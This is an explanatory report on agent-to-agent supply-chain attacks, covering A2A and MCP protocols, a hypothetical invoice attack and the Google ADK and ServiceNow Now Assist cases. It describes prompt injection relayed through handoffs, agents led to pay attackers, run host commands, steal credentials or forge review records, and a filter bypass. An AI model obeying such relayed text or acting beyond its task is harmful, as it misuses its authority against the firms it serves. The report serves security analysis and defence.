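# Agent-to-agent supply-chain attacks on enterprises, and the state of their regulation

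## What an agent-to-agent supply-chain attack is

An agent-to-agent supply-chain attack is a cyberattack that reaches its target through a chain of AI agents. The attacker gains influence over one agent, usually by planting text where that agent will read it. The agent's output then carries the attacker's instructions or false data to other agents that trust it. The attacker may never contact the company that suffers the loss. Businesses face this problem because they have begun to let agents sort requests, write code, make purchases and deal directly with other firms' agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that most existing security frameworks assume predictable control flow and fixed trust boundaries, which multi-agent systems lack.

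### Agents and what they read

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that it uses to work towards a goal. The model itself only produces text. Tools are programs that turn some of that text into actions, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or sending a payment order. Software around the model runs the tool the model chooses and returns the result, and the model then picks the next step until the task is done. An agent's authority is whatever its credentials and tools allow it to do, so an agent that can read and pay invoices has much more authority than one that can only read them.

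At each step, the model decides what to do from its context, which is all the text it is given. The context holds the developer's standing instructions and the user's request, along with web pages, emails and documents that tools have fetched. Prompt injection exploits this mixture by placing text where a model will read it, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction. An attacker can type such text to the model directly. In the indirect form, which matters more for attacks between agents, the attacker leaves it in an outside source that the agent is meant to process. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on running agents, describes how a tool such as a browser or an email connection fetches the untrusted content, and the model receives it in one block with the user's query. Material that should have been passive data then works as a command, although the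 attacker has not touched the model, the developer's instructions or the servers.

Many systems divide a job among several agents. A handoff is the passing of a task, message or result from one agent (the upstream agent) to another (the downstream agent). It can happen through a formal message or through shared memory, which Nguyen and colleagues mention in their definition of multi-agent systems. Even a comment on a web page is a handoff if a second agent reads it and acts on it. A handoff usually loses the text's provenance, which is the record of where it came from and who could have altered it.

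### The protocols that connect them

Two open protocols standardise these connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents find each other and exchange tasks. According to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the same server often uses both, so that an agent can accept work from another agent over A2A and call its own tools over MCP to complete it. Google released A2A in April 2025 and handed it over to the Linux Foundation two months later. Version 1.0 became final in March 2026, and in August the project moved into the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP.

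An A2A exchange starts with an agent card, a description that an agent publishes of itself and that other agents read when choosing a partner. The card gives the agent's name, abilities, address and login requirements. The client agent sends a message, and the remote agent can answer at once or open a task, which has an identifier and a state such as "working" or "completed". The remote agent returns the finished product, such as a price quote, as an artifact. The protocol treats the remote agent as opaque, so the client sees none of its tools, memory or internal plan. A company can therefore offer an agent to customers without exposing how it works, but the customer's agent cannot see what the other agent read before it answered.

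Identity checks do not fill that gap. Before version 1.0, Red Hat (2025) explained that A2A handles an agent's identity at the connection, outside the messages agents exchange. Version 1.0 added signed agent cards, which let a client verify cryptographically whose card it is reading. A client can therefore be quite sure which agent it is dealing with without knowing where a figure in that agent's reply came from.

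It is hard to say how many companies already work this way. The Linux Foundation's press release *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports production use in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations, and says more than 60 organisations support a companion protocol for payments by agents. The Foundation was promoting its own project, and an organisation that "supports" a standard may not have deployed it. Still, the release shows that the large cloud providers now build for purchases negotiated between two firms' agents.

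### The four steps

Supply-chain attacks in general have an established definition. NIST's glossary entry *supply chain attack* describes an incident in which an adversary exploits vulnerabilities in the supply network behind the target's products or services. Two notes widen this to include attacks at any point in a system's life and supply networks inside the target organisation as well as outside it. CISA (2021), the US cybersecurity agency, described the software version more narrowly, as an attack in which an intruder gets into a vendor's network and uses malicious code to compromise the software before the vendor ships it. Its example was the attack on SolarWinds, whose Orion product carried the compromise to customers.

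The broad account fits agents well, but the narrow one does not, because an attack through agents may involve no break-in and no malicious code. Yang and colleagues point out that the makers of a conventional program can check its list of components before release, whereas an agent gathers much of what it depends on while it runs, from documents, data and tools that it selects. They call anyone who plants text in those sources a "runtime supplier". An upstream agent's output is another such source, and the attack through it has four steps.

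1. Text that the attacker controls enters the context of one agent.
2. That agent passes the attacker's content on in a handoff, either as an instruction or as false data.
3. A second agent trusts the handoff, which means only that it uses the content without an independent check.
4. The second agent acts on the content with its own authority.

A longer chain repeats the middle steps. The harm comes at the last step, where the second agent becomes a confused deputy, the security term for a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. Agents can do a lot in this role because, as Yang and colleagues point out, developers often give them broad permissions and long-lived credentials so that tasks do not stall halfway.

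In a hypothetical attack, a supplier runs a quoting agent that reads open customer tickets, looks up prices and sends quotes. A buyer runs a purchasing agent that requests quotes, checks them against an approved budget and pays. An attacker posing as a customer opens a ticket with the supplier, containing text written so that the quoting agent will treat it as an instruction to put a different bank account on its quotes. The quoting agent reads the ticket as part of its normal work and follows the instruction. When the purchasing agent next requests a quote, the reply lists the right goods at the right price, but with the attacker's bank details. The purchasing agent correctly confirms that the quote came from the supplier's agent and that the price is within budget, then pays €180,000 to the attacker.

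The attacker in this example had permission only to open a ticket. The quoting agent could write quotes, but only the purchasing agent could move money, and it never saw the ticket. Any other company that asks for a quote while the ticket stays open may also receive the same account number.

Attacks also differ in what passes between agents. In this one, the prompt injection happened only at the supplier, and the buyer received a false account number with no instruction attached. The buyer's agent did its assigned job with the wrong input, and a filter that searched incoming messages for hidden instructions would have found none. In other attacks, the instruction itself is passed on. For example, a public-facing agent in the code repository of Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) could be induced to post a comment that triggered a more privileged agent. Nguyen and colleagues describe a third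 pattern, in which one agent builds the details of a tool call from untrusted data and another executes the call. The second agent has only the finished request, without the source material that a single agent doing both jobs would have had.

### Where the class begins and ends

A prompt injection that stops at one agent is not an agent-to-agent supply-chain attack. If the poisoned ticket had made the quoting agent email its price list to the attacker, the supplier would have had a serious incident, but no second agent would have taken part. The running example in Yang and colleagues' survey is excluded for the same reason. A software travel agent looking for a hotel reads a blog post that mentions a discount and installs a code library that the post recommends. That is a weakness in the agent's supply chain, but it involves only one agent.

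*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), the report on the Google repository by the security company Pillar Security, draws the same boundary between two pieces of research. In the earlier work, an agent read a planted message on a public page, ran tools in an environment that held secrets, and sent the secrets out itself. In the later work, the agent useful to an attacker started only for trusted project members, so an outsider had to go through another agent that counted as a member.

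Code theft and code tampering also fall outside the definition, unless an agent relays the result. An intruder who copies a supplier's source code, or inserts malware into a software update as in the SolarWinds case, is carrying out an older kind of attack, even if the supplier runs agents. The attack becomes agent-to-agent if a coding agent picks up the tampered package and passes it to a deployment agent that installs it. The same distinction applies to skills, which are installable packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that extend what an agent does. If a person installs a poisoned skill on one agent, that is an ordinary supply-chain problem, but it becomes an agent-to-agent attack if that agent passes the skill's instructions to a second agent that follows them.

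A failure with no attacker falls outside the definition used here, which, like NIST's, requires an adversary. For example, the quoting agent might garble the account number, causing the buyer to pay a stranger. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar error, in which one agent extracts the wrong user's identifier from a conversation and the next agent fetches that user's account. The loss may be the same as in an attack, and some of the same controls would catch the error.

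By contrast, an attack counts whether or not it crosses a company boundary. Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, distinguishes between local A2A agents, which run inside the same application as the agent that calls them, and remote ones, which take on tasks over a network from other systems or organisations. The four steps work in both settings. If the buyer had one agent that summarised incoming invoices and another that paid them, a poisoned invoice could pass between the two without leaving the company. NIST's note on internal supply networks supports counting such a case. Counting it is also practical, because a company that vetted only its outside suppliers would miss it.

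eSecurity Planet's *When AI Agents Go Rogue* describes a technique that Unit 42 calls agent session smuggling, in which a malicious agent slips harmful instructions into an A2A conversation already under way. This is a borderline case because the attacker may own the upstream agent and so have no need to trick it. The rest of the sequence is unchanged, so it makes sense to include the technique. It would make less sense to include a person who sends a forged message straight to the victim's agent, because there is no upstream agent to make the message more credible.

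### Names in use

The term "agent-to-agent supply-chain attack" has no settled meaning, even among the security vendors who use versions of it. Lisichkin calls the Google finding, published in August 2026, the first practical case of "agent-to-agent exploitation" in a real production environment. Yet six months earlier another vendor, Straiker, had announced that criminals were already widely exploiting an "agent-to-agent attack chain". Its report, *Built on ClawHub, Spread on Moltbook* (Somalkar and Regalado, 2026), describes a malicious skill called bob-p2p, which a human posing as an agent promoted to real agents on a social network built for them.

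The two claims conflict largely because the companies define the attack differently. Pillar meant an outsider turning one working agent against another. Straiker counted any campaign that exploits agents' trust in what appear to be fellow agents. Its case fits the four-step definition only loosely, because the supposed upstream agent was a person. Both companies sell AI security, so claiming to have found the first case, or an epidemic, is good publicity for either.

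Other labels have followed. SecurityWeek's *Autonomous AI Agents Provide New Class of Supply Chain Attack* reported Straiker's case and its claim of novelty. The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, listed the Google case as *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), though software generated the summary and the OECD does not present the monitor's entries as its official view. The academic paper *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues, 2026) uses "prompt infection" for an injection that arises inside a system, for instance through another agent. The term describes the spread of instructions well but fits the false bank details rather poorly.

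OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its ranked lists of software risks, has no single entry for agent-to-agent supply-chain attacks in its top ten for agents. The three nearest entries, in Microsoft's short wording, each cover part of the attack. "Insecure inter-agent communication" concerns messages that an attacker spoofs, intercepts or manipulates because authentication or integrity checks are weak, but the supplier's quote was authentic and arrived intact. "Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities" covers compromised third-party agents, which fits the quoting agent fairly well but would not fit an invoice reader in the buyer's own accounts department. "Identity and privilege abuse" includes the exploitation of delegated trust, so it comes closest to describing the moment when the purchasing agent pays.

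## How attacker-controlled text gains authority between agents

The attack depends on its third step, in which one agent uses another's output without checking it. The software that connects agents makes this step easy because it often drops the labels that would let a model treat text from an unknown source with suspicion. Theoretical work describes the result both as text gaining authority and as a misuse of an agent's authority.

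### Instruction levels

Each message in a model's context carries a role label, and developers train the model to rank the roles. The developer's system message comes first, then the user's request, then whatever tools return. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) adds earlier conversation to the ranking, making it system > user > history > tool. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. An email that a tool fetches may therefore inform the model, but it should not overrule the user who asked for it. Models need this ranking because the same email can be data in one context and an instruction in another, so its wording alone is not enough to tell them how to treat it.

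The large developers publish their own rules for deciding which instructions their models should follow. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* puts a "Chain of Command" at the core of the company's rules. Anthropic uses "principals" for those whose instructions its Claude models should give weight to: the company itself, the operators who build on its platform, and users. Such labels have never perfectly matched where text comes from. An early OpenAI draft (2024) defined the "user" role as input from end users or "a catch-all for data". The rules at the time also required models to treat instructions inside quoted text, attachments and tool outputs only as information, a requirement that thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec* called "very good". But data that a developer pasted into a user message without quotation marks would still have had the user's authority.

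The ranking is also learned, and models sometimes break it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that give too much weight to a user's request when a system message forbids it. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), models learn fewer than five levels because the role labels are fixed during training. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a list of five: platform rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for each user, the user's message, and data or tool outputs. Even this list has no level for a message from another agent, so the software has to give such a message one of the existing labels. The label it chooses affects how readily the model will obey the message.

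### How a handoff raises the level

*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracks the authority of text using three levels, tool < user < system, where "system" includes any standing instructions that rank above an ordinary user request. L₀(*c*) is the level at which a piece of text *c* first entered an agent's context, and Lₖ(*c*) is its level after software has carried it into *k* further contexts. L₀(*c*) never changes, but software sets the text's current level afresh each time it builds a context. The text has escalated if Lₖ(*c*) > L₀(*c*).

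Take a company in which one agent sorts incoming invoices and another pays them.

1. The sorting agent opens an invoice with a file-reading tool. Everything in the invoice, including a line that an attacker wrote, enters at tool level, so L₀ = tool.
2. The sorting agent writes a task for the payment agent and includes the attacker's line.
3. The software starts a new context for the payment agent and puts the task under the "user" label, because that is where tasks go. Now L₁ = user.
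4. The payment agent reads the line as part of a request from its user.

The provenance disappears at the third step, where the payment agent's context holds a request but nothing to show that one line of it came from a stranger's invoice. In ordinary prompt injection, the model itself mistakenly "upcasts" data into instructions, as Yang and colleagues put it. In a handoff, the software can do this before the downstream model reads the text. That model can then rank its labels exactly as its developers intended and still follow the attacker, so better training in the ranking would not prevent this. Training could still help the upstream agent avoid passing the line on.

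Text can also rise to the system level if an agent saves it in a settings file that a later agent loads as standing instructions. He and colleagues found that different coding agents load the same instruction file, AGENTS.md, at different levels. OpenAI's Codex loads it at user level, while Kimi and OpenCode load it at system level. If an agent opens an ordinary project file with a reading tool, the contents enter at tool level.

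A rise in level does no harm by itself, since the model may refuse the request or lack the tools to carry it out. Some attacks also work without one. The false bank account in the supplier's quote could stay at tool level throughout and still receive the €180,000, because the purchasing agent took it as a fact, which doesn't require a higher level. The model of levels therefore explains relayed instructions well but explains little about relayed false information.

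### The carriers

**Task messages** are the most direct carrier, and the one where levels of authority matter most. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisational boundaries, notes that developers generally do not train models to question the authority of a user who sends a prompt. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes the consequence: an agent with little authority forges a message, and an agent with more accepts it as legitimate. The direction of the message probably matters too, because software tends to present a task to the receiving agent as a request, whereas the answer often comes back as a tool result. If so, an attacker who wants an instruction obeyed gains more from using the outgoing task, while one who only needs a false figure believed can use the answer.

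Summaries can make a weakly sourced claim look established by leaving out the upstream model's assessment of it. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) uses 100 fictional scenarios in which several web pages repeat a claim that goes back to one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post. When asked directly, GPT-4o judged 97 of the 100 correctly. When the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's verdict to the summary cut that to 3. The experiment involved no attacker, but someone who planted a single forum post would benefit from the same omission.

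Warnings also weaken as agents pass them on. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) found that handoffs weakened restrictions an upstream agent had correctly identified, although their subject matter survived. "Do not pay until the supplier confirms the new account" might become "supplier has a new account, confirmation pending". *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that claims changed and picked up unsupported details as they passed through a series of agents. Without a source attached, a later agent has trouble telling the original information from what earlier agents added.

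Through **shared memory**, an attacker's text can take effect weeks after it was planted. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes a hypothetical help-desk agent investigating a login failure for a user named Bob. The agent reads a support-log entry, sent from a phishing address, that says Bob is a verified administrator. It grants Bob administrator rights and records in its memory that he has them. A later session trusts Bob's requests because of that record. A second agent reading the same memory would find a statement in the company's own files, with no trace of the phishing address.

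*MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned memory, classes this as a failure of provenance or authority, in which a weak source overrides a stronger one. The test is where the record came from, so a true record can fail it as well as a false one. Agents seem poor at checking this. Tests in *AgentCanary* (2026) suggest that most agents examine stored knowledge less carefully than fresh input, though Claude Opus 4.6 was a clear exception. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites evidence that poisoned content spreads more readily through shared memory than between agents with separate memories.

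Clients read **agent cards** before any task begins, so whoever writes a card can try to influence which agent a client chooses. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) sorts ten manipulations into three groups: steering the selection, misrepresenting what an agent can do, and evading validation. The same study probed 36.1 million internet domains and found only 310 public cards. This suggests the open market for A2A agents is still tiny, but the search could not count cards on companies' internal networks.

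He and colleagues map an installed **skill** to two levels, with its short description at system level and its body at user level when an agent invokes it. A skill that an agent first reads on a public website enters at tool level, so it gains authority once it is installed. Agents also write skills for themselves and for one another. *EVOMAL* (2026) studies coding agents that read an infected skill and copy the infection into new skills they write, which can keep the attack going after a defender deletes the attacker's originals.

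**Comments that trigger another agent** get their authority from the account that posts them, as in the Google repository. The attack can therefore succeed even if the second agent's software correctly labels the comment as outside text.

### Whose intention a message carries

Signed agent cards identify an agent but do not cover what it sends. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that A2A defines no integrity fields for messages or the results that agents return. Signing those too would reveal tampering in transit, but it would not help if an attacker's text had misled the sender before it signed.

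In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, one agent extracted the requirements from a user's request, and ordinary code signed the list and later checked the final decision against it. The researchers then inserted one adversarial line before the signing. The share of runs that ended in a decision breaking the user's requirements rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with the small open model Qwen3-8B, and from 16.7% to 97.2% with another, gemma-4-12b. In every bad decision under this attack, the list was already corrupt when the code signed it. The tasks were synthetic and the attacks followed fixed templates, so the percentages may not carry over to real companies. The weakness would still exist there, because a signature remains valid even if the list was corrupted before signing. The researchers also cite a similar finding about AP2, a payment protocol for agents, where text in a product description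 led agents to sign for purchases that their users had not intended.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem using a delegation graph, which records who gave authority to whom, and a provenance graph, which records where content came from and where it can flow. Authentication helps with the delegation graph because it establishes which agent is making a request. Before allowing an action, a system also has to check whether the content that prompted it came from a source with the authority to do so. In the supplier example, every delegation is valid, and the fault appears only in the provenance graph, which traces the account number back to a stranger's ticket.

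This is another example of the confused deputy problem, which is much older than language models. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) describes the classic case, in which a compiler had permission to write statistics into a protected directory. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the file. The paper's formal definition requires that the user who lacks the privilege send a request to the deputy, which in this case is the compiler.

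An attack through agents does not fit this definition neatly, because the attacker in the supplier example never sends the purchasing agent anything. The request passes through the quoting agent, which is not malicious and may not detect that it is relaying someone else's request. This also defeats a common remedy, which is to make the deputy act with the requester's permissions instead of its own. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses that test, defining an agent as a confused deputy if it reaches a resource that the authenticated user behind the task could not reach directly. The test catches an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries, but it misses the €180,000 payment because the buyer's employee was entitled to pay suppliers. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) has a broader definition that fits better, in which the agent is authorised but the use is not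 intended.

Researchers disagree about the underlying cause. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and traced every attack on agents' tools to "principal trust inversion", a fault in whom the agent trusts. That is a sweeping result for a survey coded by one person, and it covers only the tool layer, which Chu separates from coordination between agents. *DelegateGuard* (2026) attributes the attacks to "delegation without attenuation", meaning that a subtask inherits more authority than it needs and keeps it too long. Both diagnoses fit some cases. Narrower authority would have saved the buyer if it had limited the purchasing agent to accounts that a person had approved. A lower spending limit would only have reduced the loss, because an agent that pays invoices needs some authority to spend.

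### A formal definition of privilege escalation

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, avoid the question of trust by looking only at actions. Let *q* be a user's query and T(*q*) the smallest set of actions needed to fulfil it. An agent has escalated its privileges if, at any point while the system works on *q*, it takes an action τ such that

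τ ∉ T(*q*).

Under this definition, actions include messages to other agents as well as tool calls, so an escalation can occur before any agent touches money or data. An action also includes its arguments, so paying €180,000 to the supplier and paying it to a stranger are different actions, even though the agent uses the same tool with the same permission. The definition therefore covers false data, which the model of levels does not. He et al. also use the term "privilege escalation", but they mean a rise in the rank of a text, whether or not any agent acts on it.

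Ji and colleagues derive five routes to escalation from their model: a malicious user's query, a poisoned tool result, a poisoned document in a retrieval database, an instruction from another agent, and an unverified third-party agent that misuses its own tools. They use the term "confused deputy" only for the instruction from another agent. They assume that the tools are trustworthy and that agents exceed their task only when hostile input prompts them to, which excludes honest mistakes.

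The weak point of the definition is T(*q*), which Ji and colleagues say is defined by an oracle, meaning that usually nobody knows it in advance. A user who asks an agent to "sort out the supplier's invoice" has not listed the permitted steps, and two reasonable people might list different ones. The definition is good for judging an attack afterwards, or in a test where the researchers wrote the task, but it does not give a running system a rule it can apply directly. It also starts from one user's query, so it is hard to apply when a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent serve people with different ideas of what the job requires.

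### How far planted text can reach

A company can estimate its exposure without knowing any attack in detail. It can draw each agent as a point and each handoff as an arrow, then mark every agent that reads text an outsider could have written. The agents within an attacker's reach are the marked ones and any that can be reached from them by following the arrows. The company's exposure is everything these agents are authorized to do.

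The calculation needs both the authority graph and the data graph. *Airlock* (2026), a system for containing misbehaving agents, also separates them, with authority passing down a delegation tree and data spreading sideways across a separate graph. In the calculation, the arrows follow the data because planted text travels with it, and the final step takes the union of authority.

Suppose a company runs these five agents:

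| Agent | Reads outside text? | Authority | Sends handoffs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Yes, supplier emails | Read the mailbox | Briefing |
| Research | Yes, web pages | Search the web | Briefing |
| Briefing | No | Edit supplier records | Payments |
| Payments | No | Pay invoices up to €200,000 | None |
| Payroll | No | Read and change salaries | Payments |

Inbox and Research are marked. Both lead to Briefing, and Briefing leads to Payments, so four of the five agents are within reach. Payroll is safe because its only arrow points away from it. Together, the four exposed agents can read the mailbox, search the web, edit supplier records and pay up to €200,000. In the worst case, an attacker who can email the company might influence all of these actions.

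If the arrow from Briefing to Payments is removed, three agents remain within reach, but payments are no longer exposed. Removing the arrow from Inbox to Briefing instead would have achieved nothing, because the path from Research would still be open.

The answer depends on the drawing being complete, and arrows are easy to miss. If Payments looks up bank details in supplier records that Briefing can edit, the records are a handoff between them, and the removed arrow is still there. If Payments has to ask Payroll for the salary total, Payroll reads the text of the question. That adds an arrow from Payments to Payroll, which in the original drawing would put all five agents within reach. A plain union can also hide what agents can do only in combination. Ji and colleagues describe the equivalent on Android phones, where one app reads a user's credentials and passes them to a second app with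 internet access, although neither could steal them alone.

The union treats a web search and a €200,000 payment as one item each. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026), which deals with stolen credentials, gives a weighted version that transfers easily. Each point gets a weight for the damage it could do. The impact of a compromise is the sum of the weights within reach of the place where it starts, and multiplying by the probability of a compromise there gives the expected impact. Assume weights of 5 for Inbox, 1 for Research, 10 for Briefing and 100 for Payments, with a 10% chance that an attack starts at Inbox and a 20% chance that it starts at Research:

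- With all the arrows, the total is 0.1 × (5 + 10 + 100) + 0.2 × (1 + 10 + 100) = 33.7.
- Without the arrow from Briefing to Payments, it is 0.1 × (5 + 10) + 0.2 × (1 + 10) = 3.7.

One arrow accounts for almost nine-tenths of the risk. The sum counts Briefing and Payments once for each starting point, so it is an upper bound. All these methods also assume that every arrow can carry any content the attacker chooses. A handoff limited to "yes" or "no" could still carry a false answer, but it could hardly carry an instruction.

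### The arithmetic of spread

Reach shows where planted text could go, but not how likely it is to get there. If the text has a 0.6 chance of taking hold at each handoff, and the handoffs are independent, its chance of getting through five in a row is 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078, or about 8%, so a long chain looks fairly safe. The 0.6 is only an illustration, as measured rates vary widely with the model and the set-up.

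A network of agents looks much less safe if each agent has many contacts. If each compromised agent passes the text to three others, and each handoff has a 60% chance of success, it compromises 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 of them on average. The fifth round then brings an average of 1.8⁵ ≈ 19 new compromises. This matches the 8% chance that all five handoffs in a single chain succeed, because there are 3⁵ = 243 such chains and 8% of 243 is about 19. The attacker's odds are therefore poor only if they need to compromise one particular agent.

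Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic. *Epidemic amplification by correlated superspreading* (2025) describes the standard model, a branching process, in which an outbreak can continue indefinitely only if each case causes more than one new case on average. If each case has three contacts and a 0.6 chance of infecting each one, it causes 1.8 new cases on average, but the outbreak still dies out by chance about 10% of the time.

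These figures assume that each agent passes the text on once. *AgentWorm* (2026) instead models a compromised agent that keeps infecting its contacts every cycle until someone cleans it up. In the paper's baseline, 5% of compromised agents are cleaned up per cycle, so an agent stays compromised for 20 cycles on average. At 1.8 new cases per cycle, it would cause 36 in that time if fresh targets never ran out. The model also assumes a homogeneous network, in which every agent has the same number of contacts. Few companies have agent networks like that, and a payment agent may talk to only two others.

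Differences between agents do not necessarily slow the spread of a compromise. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) gives an example with two classes of agent. Neither class could sustain an outbreak alone, because each compromised agent infects, on average, fewer than one other agent of its class. Infections between the classes raise the combined growth factor to 1.092, just above the 1 needed to sustain an outbreak. A company that tested its email agents and coding agents separately could therefore find both safe and miss that an outbreak could persist across the two. The example uses synthetic inputs, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

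The weakest assumption is that each handoff succeeds or fails independently. Many agents run on the same model with similar instructions, so text that works on one will probably work on the next. In the extreme case, 60% of attack texts work on every agent and the rest work on none. The average success rate per handoff is still 60%, but the chance of getting through five in a row rises from 8% to 60%. With three contacts per agent, the expected number of new compromises in the fifth round rises from 19 to about 146, although 40% of attacks fail at the first handoff.

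Other departures from independence favour the defender. Agents may paraphrase the text until it stops working, and in a small company the three contacts will often be agents the attack has already reached. *EVOMAL* has to assume that agents copy an infection from another agent's skill as readily as from the attacker's original, an assumption that may not hold after several rounds of rewriting.

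## Cases found in working systems

### Google's Agent Development Kit

The best-documented chain between two agents in a working system was in a Google software project, the Agent Development Kit, which is a toolkit for building agents. Google keeps the kit's Python version in a public repository on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Anyone with an account can report a problem by opening an "issue" or propose a code change through a "pull request". A maintainer then decides whether to merge the change. Malicious code that got into the repository could end up in the agents that other companies build with the kit.

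The maintainers had given some of this work to agents. A public-facing triage agent read new pull requests and could label them and post comments. Other agents, which ran on Google's Gemini models, could review a proposed change or carry out a written request, but only for people the project trusted. A project member or collaborator started one of these agents by mentioning it in a comment, which the software then gave the agent as its prompt.

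This rule failed because, as Lisichkin noticed, the triage agent posted as adk-bot, an ordinary user account with collaborator status, and not as a GitHub bot. The software therefore treated its comments like any other collaborator's. An outsider who could influence what the triage agent wrote could start the Gemini agents and choose their instructions.

Lisichkin tested the idea in a replica of the repository. At first the triage model ignored the planted text, because its standing instructions were to follow the project's contribution guidelines. It complied once the text looked like part of the procedure in those guidelines. The agent then posted the comment, which started the Gemini agent with Lisichkin's request. Another researcher had already made the triage agent in the live repository post a harmless marker, so the first step worked there too. Lisichkin does not report running the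 whole chain on the live system.

The Gemini agent was supposed to use only a limited set of GitHub tools over MCP. But the maintainers had not restricted its other tools, so it could also run commands on the machine that hosted the job. From there, an attacker could copy the job's access token. The token did not allow code changes, but its holder could edit other people's comments and submit or dismiss reviews.

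That is enough to forge the record of a code review. In Lisichkin's scenario, the attacker first earns a reputation with honest contributions, then submits a pull request that contains malicious code. After a collaborator has looked at it briefly, the attacker opens a second pull request that contains the planted text. The agents that process the second request alter the record of the first, so that the collaborator appears to have asked for an automated review and the change appears to have passed. A maintainer who relies on this record might merge the code.

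Lisichkin reported the flaw on June 2, 2026, and Google accepted the report the next day. On July 9, Google's reward panel decided not to pay for it because the panel does not reward attacks that depend on deceiving a person. Pull requests do not merge automatically after a bot's review, so a maintainer would still have had to merge the malicious one. Google gave the report an honourable mention and hardened the repository. It did not dispute that one agent could start the other, only how much impact the attack would have. Its argument is reasonable because the maintainer could still have read the code and seen the problem, although the attack would have worked by giving the maintainer a reason to check less carefully.

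Over the weekend after Lisichkin's discovery, the project opened a second attack path by adding two more automated jobs built on Antigravity, Google's library for making agents. In one, an analysis agent ran whenever an outsider opened or updated an issue or pull request, and posted comments to help the maintainers. In the other, a repair agent wrote code to fix a reported problem, but only after a trusted person requested it in a comment. The analysis agent also posted as adk-bot, so text planted in an issue could lead it to make the request itself and start the repair agent.

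This path exposed more valuable credentials. A filter was meant to confine the repair agent to two programs for managing code, but Lisichkin found three ways around it. One of them needed no evasion at all, because the permitted programs already ran with adk-bot's credentials. An attacker who had done nothing more than open an issue could have run commands on the host machine and read three secrets there:

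- adk-bot's long-lived access token
- a Google API key
- the key to a Google Cloud service account

Lisichkin sent Google a video of the chain, from the planted text to the theft of the adk-bot token.

Lisichkin could not tell from outside whether a thief could have used the adk-bot token to put code straight into the main branch. Google later confirmed that the cloud key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for running AI models, in a project set aside for managing GitHub. An attacker might have been able to steal the credentials without the second agent, because the analysis agent ran on the same script and had the adk-bot token and Google Cloud credentials in its own environment.

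Lisichkin reported this path on June 5. By July 2 the maintainers had removed both jobs from the repository, although the adk-bot token still had broad permissions. On July 16 Google said it rated the impact lower than Lisichkin had, because code goes through a further internal import and review before it enters Google's codebase. That review does not protect against the use of stolen credentials. Google confirmed the fix on July 21. It had not yet decided on a reward for the second report when Pillar Security published its account on August 3.

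Researchers found these flaws, and Pillar reports no malicious use of either, though Lisichkin gave Google a log of injection attempts that other people had made in the repository. At least one of those people was the researcher who had planted the marker. The first path includes all four steps in the definition: the attacker's text enters the triage agent's context through a pull request, the agent passes it on in a comment, the Gemini agent treats the comment as a collaborator's request, and it acts with its own token. Pillar had a commercial interest in a dramatic result, but Google accepted both reports and made repairs, which is good evidence that the flaws were real. Their severity is more debatable, since Lisichkin acknowledges that safeguards such as required human review stopped them from compromising the repository.

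### ServiceNow's Now Assist

In November 2025, nine months before Pillar's report, Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, described a similar chain in Now Assist, ServiceNow's set of AI agents. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run help desks and other internal services. Costello showed that a Now Assist agent with harmless duties could recruit more powerful agents to carry out an attacker's instructions. AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents.

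Now Assist agents can find one another without a developer connecting them in advance. If an agent cannot finish a job alone, a component called the Orchestrator looks for another that can. This requires three conditions, all of which ServiceNow's default settings met. The language model must support discovery, as both available models did. Each agent must be marked as discoverable, which happened when an administrator published it. The agents must also belong to the same team, and the software put them in one automatically when an administrator deployed them to the same chat channel. According to Costello, administrators often did not realise that they had created a team.

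Costello set up two of ServiceNow's standard agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One read and sorted help-desk tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. Costello then created a user who could open tickets but not read anyone else's, and as that user opened a ticket with planted text in its description. When the administrator later asked the sorting agent to deal with the ticket, it called the record-keeping agent, which read a confidential ticket and copied its contents into the new user's ticket, where that user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

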